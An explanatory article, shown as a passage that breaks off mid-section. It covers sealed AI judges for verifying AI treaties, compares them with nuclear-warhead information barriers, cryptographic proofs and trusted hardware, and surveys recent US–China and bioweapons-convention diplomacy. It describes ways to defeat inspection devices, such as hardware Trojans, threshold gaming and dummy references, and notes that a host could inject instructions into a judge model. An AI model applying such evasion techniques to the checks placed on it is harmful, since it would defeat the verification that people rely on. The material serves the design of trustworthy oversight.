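# Sealed AI judges for checking compliance with international AI agreements

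## What a sealed AI judge is and why states might want one

A sealed AI judge is an AI model that reads a state's secret records on an isolated computer and can release only an answer from a short agreed list, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". It has been proposed for treaties that limit how states develop AI. Two rivals might sign such a treaty and still refuse to show each other their code, training logs or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The sealed judge would read that material in place of a foreign inspector.

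### An inspection from start to finish

The inspection below is invented, but its general design comes from *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), which calls the arrangement a trusted capable model environment.

Suppose states A and B agree not to train any AI model on material chosen to teach it how to make biological weapons, and B wants to check a model that A has finished training. The two governments first agree on which AI model will act as judge, the exact question it will get, the kinds of files it may receive and the words it may output. They choose the question "Did this training run use material selected to teach the production of biological weapons?" The judge may answer "compliant" if the run did not use such material and "not compliant" if it did.

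On the day, A's engineers load the training code, training data and logs onto a computer with no network connection, in a building that both sides guard. B's engineers confirm that the computer holds the agreed judge and that the files match digital fingerprints A handed over during training. The judge then examines the files. It might find a folder of virology papers and have to decide whether A included them to teach weapons work or as part of a general science library. Its working notes stay inside the computer. A filter on the only output lets through one of the two permitted answers and blocks everything else.

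The answer "compliant" appears on a screen. The operators cut the power, which erases the memory, and A's engineers take their records home. If everything worked, B has learned only that answer.

The virology folder is the reason to use an AI model here. An ordinary program could search the files for banned terms, but it could not determine why the papers were there. Shumailov and colleagues propose their scheme for tasks like this, where the answer depends on meaning and nobody can write the question as a precise formula. They acknowledge that a cryptographic method comes with a proof that it is correct and private, whereas confidence in their scheme rests on weaker, practical evidence that the model and its enclosure behave as expected.

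### The basic terms

The host (A in the example) is the state or company whose secret material is inspected. The inspecting party (B) is the state that wants assurance. AI papers usually call them the prover and the verifier. Under a treaty that binds both sides, each would be the host at some times and the inspecting party at others.

A's digital fingerprints are commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different string. Suppose that in March, A sends B the string for that month's training log. B cannot reconstruct the log from the string. When A produces a log in September, its string will match the one B holds only if A has not changed the log since March. A match does not show that the log was accurate in March.

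B also needs to know what is running on a machine it isn't allowed to inspect. Chip makers offer a partial solution called a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. A hospital could use one to analyse patient files on a rented server without letting the server's operator read them. Large cloud companies already rent out such hardware.

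Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about exactly which program it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

where the nonce is a random number that the inspecting party has just picked. The processor takes the hash of the program, adds the nonce and signs the pair with a key locked in the hardware. If B receives the hash of the agreed judge together with its own number, it knows that the right program is running and that nobody has replayed an old statement. All of this assumes that both sides trust the company that made the chip. Duddu and He make that assumption explicitly. It is a much bigger one between Washington and Beijing than between two customers of the same cloud provider.

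A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. If A has committed to a list of how much computing each of its training runs used, it could prove that the total is under a treaty ceiling without revealing any entry. But someone must first express the statement as an exact calculation, which is easy for a total and hard for a question about why certain papers are in a folder.

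### Why rivals need to check what they least want to show

Not every AI treaty would need a sealed judge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, studied several types of possible agreement and found that some resemble older deals on sensitive information and dual-use goods, and are about as difficult to verify. But checking rules on what a developer does inside its computers may require the data and the code. Without special tools, an inspector standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing.

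That data and code are also what the host guards most closely. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that states fear a rival will find weaknesses in their military or industrial systems, and companies fear losing the insights behind their lead. Human inspectors add to the worry because they remember what they see, a problem arms controllers already knew from their work on nuclear warheads. Harack argues for computer code because programmers can write it to retain nothing, and both sides can read every byte of it in advance.

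This argument fits ordinary software better than it fits a sealed judge. Both sides can confirm that they hold the same AI model, byte for byte, but nobody can read its billions of learned numbers the way an engineer reads a program. They therefore have to rely on the enclosure and the exit filter for much of the assurance that, in Harack's account, would come from inspecting the code.

The inspecting party also has secrets. Harack gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may have to contain some of that knowledge. A host that knows the test in detail can also prepare for it and pass while defying the rule's purpose. In the invented inspection, A helped write the question and had months to think about how its records would look. Harack proposes keeping each side's material private from the other, but that would give up some of the openness that made the judge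 acceptable to A.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has already demonstrated a modest version of private checking with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Participants could inspect one another's code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks that this approach, built on commercial TEEs, could already work at scale for material of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. He would not count on it for state secrets, because commercial TEEs were not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power. The Oxford group expects that a scalable system for the most sensitive work would take serious investment in data-centre security and perhaps a few years of intense effort.

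### What governments have asked for

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" and lead other countries in using it to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans biological weapons but gives its members no standing way to check one another's compliance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the members to worry less about the details of the proposal and make use of the political opening. The opening was unexpected because talks on verification had largely stagnated since the United States refused to support a draft scheme in 2001, according to the same Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary.

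There were few details about the system. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, gives the most concrete reading of what it might do. Members of the convention already exchange voluntary annual reports. AI could translate these reports, compare them with each other and with public budgets, patents and scientific papers, and flag oddities, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and governments could then decide whether to ask questions through the consultations the treaty already allows.

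The article also describes the limits. No AI system can create inspection powers that the members have not agreed to. The data are uneven too. According to the convention's support unit in 2025, 113 states had submitted reports, and 74 of them restricted access to theirs. A system that learned only from public data would examine the most open states most closely. Hostile states could feed it false information, and some governments would resist any system that one country or one company appeared to control. The article therefore suggests a one-year voluntary pilot that would mainly use public sources and the reports already available.

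Such a pilot is far from a sealed judge, and the article rejects the role that a sealed judge would play. It argues that AI should support human analysts and never decide compliance, because states are unlikely to accept "black box" judgments. It recommends explicit reasoning behind every flag and a period for the accused state to reply in writing. A sealed judge withholds its reasoning by design, since the reasoning might reveal the host's secrets. If it returned "not compliant", A would have no stated grounds to rebut and B would have none to show its allies.

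The convention's working group was still examining measures to strengthen the treaty, possibly including legally binding ones, when it met in Geneva in February 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Some observers doubt that diplomacy will get far. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismissed calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to create biological weapons as disconnected from reality.

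The United States and China have meanwhile begun to talk directly about AI. China announced a government dialogue after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, and both governments confirmed it in September. They committed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the official wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

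Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi made the broader point that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither government included such an agreement in the written statements that followed (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither had explained in public how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They would first have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Until they do, no inspector,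 human or AI, can be given a definite question to answer. At the start of December, the two presidents still had a fourth meeting ahead of them.

None of these arrangements uses a sealed judge. The published terms of the US–China dialogue provide for conversation and warnings, but not for inspecting code or logs. Duddu and He have built a working prototype of a model that answers questions about private documents inside a TEE, but they did not design it for treaties.

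A treaty that would need a sealed judge may also be some way off. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) forecasts a loose set of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures over the next year or two, rather than a single arms-control treaty. The reason it gives is that neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. But even the planned US-China incident channel raises the problem of secrecy on a small scale. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

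### Four ways to check secret AI work

Supporters of the AI judge would let an agreed model read the host's records and would rely on the sealed machine and the short list of answers to protect the host's secrets. Supporters of cross-checked machines would keep the sealed room but have computers from both sides check each other's results, so that neither side has to trust a single shared device. Supporters of mathematical proof would have the host use cryptography to prove its compliance, so that nobody has to trust an AI model's judgment. Supporters of open human inspection argue that people with broad access to sites, staff and records can notice things the agreed questions don't cover, and that states should accept some loss of secrecy in return.

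## How nuclear inspectors tried to check warheads without seeing them

Since the 1960s, arms controllers have looked for a way to confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear warhead without letting the inspector learn the warhead's design. Weapons laboratories built devices that take secret measurements and show only a pass or fail result. A sealed AI judge would do much the same with documents, so it would probably have many of the same problems.

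US and Russian inspectors have mostly not had to check warheads themselves. Their countries' treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count, and assigned an agreed number of warheads to each, as Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. This method misses warheads in storage. It also misses non-strategic (mostly short-range) warheads, which treaties have left outside formal verification, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). A treaty that limited the total number of warheads would need inspectors to examine them one by one. Otherwise a state could send a dummy to the dismantling plant and keep the real weapon.

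### Why a warhead's radiation is secret

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays, a form of high-energy light that can pass through a container wall. A detector counts the rays at each energy to produce a chart called a gamma spectrum. Each isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) emits rays at its own energies, so an expert can use the spectrum to work out what a warhead's core is made of. Other parts of the weapon absorb some of the rays, so the spectrum also contains hints about what surrounds the core.

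A rival could use this information to study the host's weapons, and a country without nuclear weapons could use it to build them. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, points out that giving inspectors unrestricted access would therefore breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission ran trials to see whether it could prove to outsiders that it had destroyed a warhead. A 1969 report on the trials concluded that even the least intrusive demonstration would reveal many design secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

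The laboratories' answer was the information barrier, equipment that processes secret measurements and shows inspectors only an agreed non-secret result. In a simple version, a radiation detector sends its readings to a processor in a shielded box, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, sets two conditions for such a device. No classified information may reach the inspecting party, and the inspecting party must be convinced that the light reflects the real measurement. It is hard to meet both, since a box that let nothing out would fully protect the host's secrets but give the inspector no result to check.

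### Checking for agreed properties

In an attribute check, a device tests whether an item has properties the two sides chose beforehand. Russian scientists designed one such device, the AVNG, with support from two American laboratories. It tested whether a container held plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240, so a low ratio points to a weapon.

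Suppose the host brings in a container with 3.5 kg of plutonium and an isotope ratio of 0.06 (the numbers are invented). The gamma detector picks up plutonium's characteristic energies, and the processor uses them to calculate the ratio. It uses data from a neutron counter to calculate the mass. The processor finds that the ratio is below 0.1 and the mass is above 2 kg, so the light turns green. The inspector learns that the container holds more than 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, but not how much more.

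With this method, both sides can test the device on an ordinary plutonium sample that isn't secret, and nobody has to store secret data between inspections.

Its main weakness is that once both sides have fixed the thresholds, the host knows exactly which diversions will go unnoticed, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. In the example, the host could remove 1.4 kg of plutonium and the light would still turn green. The two sides can add more properties, such as the age of the plutonium or the symmetry of the object, but the inspector learns a little more about the design from each one. Yan and Glaser found broad agreement on basic properties such as the presence of plutonium, but none on the exact thresholds.

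### Comparing a warhead with a reference

In a template check, the device measures one warhead that both sides accept as genuine and stores the result as a secret template. It then measures each new item and tests whether the result matches the template. This method doesn't need thresholds for mass or composition, and nobody has to tell the inspector any of the measurements.

The templates can be surprisingly crude. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, divided the gamma spectrum into just 12 energy bands. Their device compares the count in each band of the new measurement (N) with the count in the template (T), and adds up the differences:

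χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

If the template has 10,000 counts in a band, a new count of 10,100 adds 100²/10,000 = 1 to the total, a difference typical of chance. A count of 10,600 adds 36, which would be enough on its own to turn the light red if the pass mark were 30.

At that pass mark, chance variation would cause a false alarm for about one genuine item in a thousand. Glaser and colleagues measured a 4.5 kg plutonium ball 100 times, and it passed every time by a wide margin. But real warheads of the same type differ slightly in age and manufacture, so a treaty might need a looser pass mark, which would also make cheating easier.

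Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider template checks harder to cheat than attribute checks. The difficulty is making sure that the reference warhead is genuine. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that all the items a host presents could match each other and still be empty containers. The usual suggestion is to let the inspector pick the reference at random from missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to put dummy warheads on missiles it relies on for deterrence. The two sides then have to guard the template, or the warhead itself, for as long as the treaty lasts.

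### Who supplies the device and who holds it last

Both methods depend on the box between the detector and the light. The host must confirm that the box will not reveal secrets, which is called certification, and the inspecting party must confirm that it reports the true state of the item, which is called authentication. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, consider each fairly easy to achieve separately, but doing both at once is much harder.

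The host could build the box with a hidden switch that turns the light green whenever the room is warmer than 25 degrees, and the inspecting party could build it with a hidden memory chip that records the spectrum. Each side will therefore want to take the box apart in private before the inspection. In the slides for their talk, MacArthur and colleagues reduce the dispute to the question "Who gets it last?" Whichever side examines the box first has to hand it over to the other, which could then alter it.

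In practice the host usually supplies the measuring device. Inspectors brought their own radiation equipment under two earlier US–Soviet treaties, the INF Treaty and START, but those checks did not put design secrets at risk in the same way. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, reason that protecting a warhead's design matters more than the inspector's confidence, so the host must supply the device. The host also will not let the inspector examine the device afterwards, because it has measured secret information.

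A host's engineers could hide many things in the electronics, and Philippe, Glaser and colleagues review the options in a paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip, and it may stay inactive until the chip reaches a certain age or temperature. An inspector who tests the chip at home may never recreate those conditions. Researchers had also shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering the visible wiring. Philippe and colleagues knew of no reliable way to detect this kind of sabotage.

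MacArthur and colleagues argue that the host still has reasons to take the inspector's doubts seriously, because it will be the inspector on the return visit and either side can veto the design. But they assume throughout that both governments sincerely want the agreement to work, and they don't address the case of a party that isn't committed. That is a large assumption for rivals, since inspections exist partly to catch a government that has decided to cheat.

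They also propose a rule against "black boxes", meaning any part that one side supplies and the other does not fully understand. That rule would be hard to meet with an AI model, even one that both sides had built together.

### What the prototypes showed

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed one of the first information barriers, CIVET, in 1988. CIVET used a high-resolution gamma detector and template matching, and it identified real warheads and components in US government field trials during the 1990s. The trials showed that a machine could recognise a warhead without showing anybody the spectrum, but the Americans were testing their own equipment on their own weapons.

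Sandia developed TRIS from CIVET and its own earlier devices between 1999 and 2001, in a serious attempt to satisfy an inspector from another country. It has two computers in a welded steel case. The "red" computer handles the secret measurements, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in it. Once a measurement begins, they can exchange only numbered codes, so the measured spectrum cannot reach the screen. For example, if the red computer sends the number for "template confirmed", the black one displays a message already in its memory.

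The inspector can check for tampering in several ways. Metal forms a random crystal pattern when a weld cools, and a scanner can confirm in about ten minutes that the welds on the case still match the pattern it recorded earlier. The inspector can also enter a number and have both computers calculate a hash of that number combined with their software. The results must match those from an identical machine whose software the inspector has already checked.

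In tests at Pantex, the US warhead assembly plant, TRIS reliably told different weapons and components apart. Specialists had spent two years designing this fairly simple machine to resist tampering, but its security still had gaps. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, which describes the successor to TRIS, Weber, Strother and colleagues point out that the unit that turned detector signals into a spectrum sat outside the protected case. One chip inside the case also held data that the software check did not cover.

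Two joint projects with Russia demonstrated information barriers to a foreign audience. In August 2000, Los Alamos showed Russian officials a device that checked six plutonium attributes and gave yes-or-no answers. Glaser and colleagues record only one case in which the United States certified a barrier for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, and this event fits that description. The visitors could not authenticate the equipment, so they had to take the Americans' word for what made its lights come on.

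The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. It produced the AVNG, but scientists had not finished building and certifying the device when the initiative ended. The two governments later approved more work under a separate agreement, and the device was demonstrated in the Russian city of Sarov in June 2009. The demonstration used several kilograms of plutonium and showed the device both in its secure mode and in an open mode that let the audience see more than the lights. It showed that Russian and American laboratories could cooperate on a barrier, though they took more than a decade to reach that point.

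The UK–Norway Initiative began in 2007 and was the first project of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Because Norway helped to design the barrier, the British could not use any secret information. The team tested an early version on a mock bomb that contained cobalt-60 and sodium-22 as substitutes for plutonium. In 2012 they tried the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, in samples of a few hundred grams, and then improved the calculations. By 2015 the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The two governments said the remaining challenge was to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

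They also rehearsed the human side of an inspection. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians playing inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania visited a British nuclear site that stood in for "Torland". The British would not hand over building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made. Safety rules restricted the inspectors' movements and conversations. They left without a clear picture of the building and could not tell whether the host could fool a radiation detector there. A perfect information barrier would not have solved this, because the inspectors did not know enough about its surroundings to trust the result.

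China's nuclear weapons laboratory completed its own barrier in 2011, with checks for six plutonium attributes. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes a secure processor that a second Russian laboratory developed after evaluating Sandia's. All three of the largest nuclear powers have therefore built equipment of this kind, but none has had to accept a rival's device for a real inspection.

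### Making the device easier to trust

MacArthur and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the question of who holds the box last. The two sides design it together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspecting party then randomly chooses one for the inspection and at least one more to take home, where its engineers can cut it apart. The host can agree to this because the copy that leaves the country has never been near a warhead.

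Suppose the host offers ten copies and has tampered with one. The inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of choosing that copy for the inspection, so the cheating will probably achieve nothing. If the host tampers with all ten, the inspection will certainly use a doctored machine, but the inspectors will also take one home.

The scheme works only if the engineers at home can recognise tampering, and they might miss the worst hardware Trojans. Both sides must also guard the copies continuously. MacArthur and colleagues warned that the process could become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody had studied the practical details closely.

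On-site tests are hard too. The obvious test is to give the device a sample that its makers know nothing about, but the device needs kilograms of plutonium to work and the test has to take place in the host's own building. It is hard to see how anyone could insert a sample there without the host knowing which one it was, and a dishonest host could then make the device give the right answer. MacArthur and colleagues suggest feeding in artificial electronic signals instead of plutonium, but that would leave the detector untested.

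A more recent proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues at Sandia, 2024), divides the device between the two sides. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, so it knows there is no hidden transmitter. The inspecting party supplies the firmware, the built-in program that does the calculation, so it knows the program contains no tricks. Each side also brings its own display unit. This removes some opportunities for cheating on both sides, but the inspecting party still has to trust that the host's hardware runs the program faithfully.

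Glaser and colleagues instead use technology so old and simple that there is less room to hide anything. Their device uses the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and reads the secret template from a punched card. A hash of the card lets the inspector confirm that the host brings the same one each time. The host can also give up a little secrecy to increase confidence in the machine, by covering the card with a mask that has a few openings to reveal selected numbers. For example, the host might reveal the count for an energy band that mostly contains rays from a known test source, so that the inspector can check that the count is plausible.

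### Measuring without recording the secret

All of these devices collect the secret and then try to contain it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposed a measurement that never records the secret. The method is a physical version of the zero-knowledge proofs that cryptographers use for statements about data.

A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the inside, like an X-ray. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which a passing neutron may leave a visible bubble. Before the inspection, the host secretly fills each tube with enough bubbles to cancel the image. If the warhead is genuine, every tube should end up with the same total, which both sides agreed on in advance.

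Here is a small invented example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles preloaded by the host | 800 | 500 | 100 |
| Added by the genuine warhead | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| **Total for the genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Added by a fake | 300 | 500 | 900 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,100** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

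With the genuine warhead, the inspector sees a count of 1,000 everywhere, a blank image that reveals nothing about the warhead's shape. The fake lets too many neutrons through on the left, so the inspector sees more than 1,000 there.

A dishonest host might prepare a second set of detectors to suit the fake, with 700 bubbles on the left. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under test. If the inspector pairs them as the host hoped, both images are blank and the fake passes. If not, the reference shows 900 on the left and the fake shows 1,100. The host has a 50% chance of passing one round, but only about a 3% chance of passing five.

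Random variation in the neutron counts could still leak the secret. Counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, so a count that averages 200 typically varies by about 14 and one that averages 900 by about 30. If the host preloaded exact numbers, an inspector could repeat the test many times and infer the average counts from how much the totals varied. The host therefore adds random variation to the preloads, so that the totals vary by about 32 around 1,000 in every position, whatever is inside the container.

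This approach also eases the dispute over who holds the equipment last. After a successful test the detectors contain no secret, so the inspector can take them away to examine. They also have no electronics that could hide a Trojan. Philippe and colleagues simulated the method with 367 detectors and found that an agreed total of 1,000 was enough to expose large removals or substitutions of material. Philippe later led a laboratory demonstration that compared objects without revealing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

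The Sandia panel considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of the more important parts of the idea, and noted that it could work with other kinds of detector. But the panel objected that the protocol needs the trusted reference warhead to be present at every inspection, so someone has to guard a warhead rather than a file. It also objected that each measurement could take hours, which would limit the number of rounds.

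The most serious objection is that secrecy depends on the test succeeding. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its edges appear in the image. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees only the preloads, which are 800, 500 and 100 in the example. Anyone can subtract these from 1,000 to recover the secret image. An honest host could lose its secrets through a technical fault. Philippe and colleagues acknowledged that the method might need a fail-safe against human error.

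### What happened outside the laboratory

No state appears to have used an information barrier to check a warhead under a treaty in force. Yan and Glaser's history of the field describes prototypes, exercises and demonstrations, but no treaty inspections.

Checks of this kind probably came closest to being used at Mayak, a Russian storage site for plutonium from dismantled weapons, but the planned checks never took place. In the 1990s, researchers concentrated on attribute checks because they needed to confirm that the plutonium really came from weapons. Russia then decided to convert the plutonium into unclassified forms before storing it. This left no secret for an information barrier to protect, but it also made it impossible to tell whether the material had come from a warhead.

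Politics partly explains this. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* shows that governments' interest in inspection has risen and fallen. The START treaty of 1991 had elaborate inspection rules, the Moscow treaty of 2002 had none, and New START brought them back in 2010. None of the three required anyone to look inside a warhead container, so the laboratories never had a deadline.

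The technical problem also remained. In 2011, the UK and Norway discussed their work with experts from the United States and 12 states without nuclear weapons, and the participants agreed that equipment and procedures both sides could trust still needed major development. Philippe and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no barrier had given the host perfect secrecy and the inspector perfect assurance together. A treaty might settle for less than perfection, but Glaser and colleagues reported in 2020 that no information barrier had yet been successfully authenticated, which is a more basic failure. Sandia was still working on the problem when Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) presented a third generation of TRIS in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*. It still relies on the division between a red side and a black side.

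## The case for letting an agreed AI model judge secret material

The nuclear laboratories could reduce a device's output to a red or green light because they were asking about quantities, such as whether a container held more than 2 kg of plutonium. Some rules that states might want for AI concern meaning or purpose, which are much harder to turn into a threshold. Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argue that an AI model could answer such questions while keeping the evidence secret.

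### A model in place of a trusted go-between

People who need to compare secrets have usually relied on a go-between whom they all trust. Cryptographers look for ways to do without one. Their standard illustration is a pair of millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much money either has. The computer scientist Andrew Yao set out this problem in 1982, and it gave rise to a field called secure multi-party computation. In general terms, several parties hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want to compute

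y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

The answer y must be correct, and nobody may learn anything else about another party's data.

To use this method, somebody has to write F as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they have in common. With five age groups, one company might write its list as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the other as 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The circuit compares the lists position by position and counts the places where both have a 1, which here is one. Cryptography handles this easily, and probably more efficiently than an AI model would. The circuit grows as the companies add finer age groups or more facts about each customer. Nobody knows how to write a circuit for a question like why a developer put virology papers in a training set.

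Shumailov and colleagues propose that a capable model should compute F instead. The model reads everyone's data and returns y, and the resources it needs depend mainly on how much it has to read. The parties can also write the question in ordinary language, so the diplomats who negotiated a rule could understand the judge's instruction.

The parties still depend on a go-between when a sealed model does the judging. Each side would have to trust a human go-between to be honest and to keep quiet afterwards, whereas the main protection with a sealed model is that it has no means of storing or sending what it reads.

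### What the scheme requires

That protection holds only under three conditions. First, the model must keep no state, meaning that it retains nothing from one inspection to the next. Second, the two sides must control the flow of information, so that they know in advance where data can enter and leave, and be able to confirm that the agreed model and limits are in use. Third, the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

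Shumailov and colleagues describe a hypothetical device that would nearly meet the first two. Engineers build an open model (one whose weights anybody can download) directly into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare the images with the blueprints. The chip loses its memory when the power goes off, and it sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. It can output only a number from 1 to 10. The design closely resembles the information barriers that nuclear laboratories built, with a language model in place of the plutonium calculation.

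They think a version using trusted execution environments is possible today but would meet each of the three conditions only partly. In January 2025, they noted that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics chips did not protect data in the chips' own memory or guarantee its removal. Operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between jobs.

The parties' agreement on the model, the prompt and the permitted inputs and outputs can be very short. The two millionaires might choose Gemma, an open model from Google, and instruct it to output "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. They would allow only whole numbers of a fixed size as inputs and only those two words as outputs. A millionaire who can enter only a number can't slip in an instruction to the model. A treaty inspection would lose much of this protection because the judge would have to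 accept long documents and code.

### A regulator, a business and a one-word answer

The example closest to a treaty inspection involves a regulator and a business. The regulator wants to know whether the business protects customers' data as promised, for instance by never storing passwords in readable form. The business doesn't want outsiders to look through its code. They agree on a model and a prompt instructing it to answer YES only if a break-in would endanger customers because of how the business stores their data. The model can read the code and the database but not change them. It can answer only YES or NO, and both sides receive the answer if it is YES.

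Suppose the business scrambles the passwords in its main table, but a programmer switched on a debugging feature that copies every login attempt into an ordinary text file. A program that checked only the main table would pass the business. A capable model could read the login code, trace it to the text file and find the passwords there. The regulator would learn that there was a problem without seeing any code or customer names.

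A regulator that receives a YES can usually use its legal powers to demand documents. A state that received "not compliant" from a rival's sealed computer would have no court to turn to, so it would need much more confidence in that one answer.

Shumailov and colleagues also suggest using a public model to check private software. Remote attestation can confirm that a machine is running a program with a certain hash, but B learns very little from this if it has never seen the program. The model would read A's program inside the enclosure and check it for anything that B had objected to in advance. The hardware's signed statement would then include the result. This would let A keep its software secret while giving B what they call a soft guarantee.

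### Fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors

Shumailov and colleagues compare the AI model mainly with cryptography. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also compares the AI model with a human inspector. The paper describes three ways to test the models, data and code that a host declares.

A fixed test is a program whose authors specify every step in advance. Both sides can read it and predict what it will do. But its authors have to foresee every form the host's records might take. A treaty could make this easier by requiring a standard format.

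A human auditor can design new tests during an audit. If she notices an unexplained jump in a training log, she can ask for that day's data and then for the code that selected it. But each intermediate result may be secret, and she will remember it. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues mention that the host could limit how much information reaches the auditors between tests, or the auditors could volunteer to work in physical isolation.

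An AI auditor can also choose its next test based on the last result, but its operators can wipe its memory at the end. The model's general knowledge is in its weights, which training fixed beforehand and the inspection does not change. The host's files and the auditor's notes on them exist only in the computer's working memory. Erasing that memory removes the secrets and leaves the expertise intact in every other copy of the model, provided that both sides can confirm the erasure.

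In the earlier example of the folder of virology papers, the judge might look up when the papers entered the training set and find that thousands of geology and chemistry papers arrived in the same week. That would support the explanation that A was building a general science library. If the virology papers arrived alone, the judge could check which ones A had chosen and whether A had given them extra weight in training. The judge can base each step on what it found in the one before, without B seeing any of them.

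Baker and colleagues point out that what auditors may report can range from a single yes or no to as much as they like. In between, a treaty might allow a fixed amount of extra detail, such as which part of a declaration deserves a closer look. Two states could therefore start with a one-word answer and allow more detail as they gained confidence.

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI auditors would be capable and reliable enough, and they expected logistical and cybersecurity problems. They wrote the detailed procedures in their appendices for fixed tests, in case neither kind of auditor was available.

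### Agentic Witnessing

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) turned the idea of an AI auditor into a detailed protocol and tried it on real software. He works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

The host first hashes every file, then hashes the list of hashes, which commits the host to their contents before the inspecting party asks any questions. The host also limits the session, for example to 40 questions from the inspecting party and 50 requests by the judge to the host's files per question. The judge starts inside a trusted execution environment, and both sides use remote attestation to confirm that it is the agreed model.

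The inspecting party's own AI agent takes a broad requirement, such as that some code implements the method described in a paper, and breaks it into true-or-false questions. It chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. To answer, the judge can list the host's files, search them or read one. It hashes every file it reads and stops the audit if the hash differs from the one on the list. A filter written in ordinary code lets out only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

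The judge and the host also keep a running fingerprint of everything that passes between them:

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

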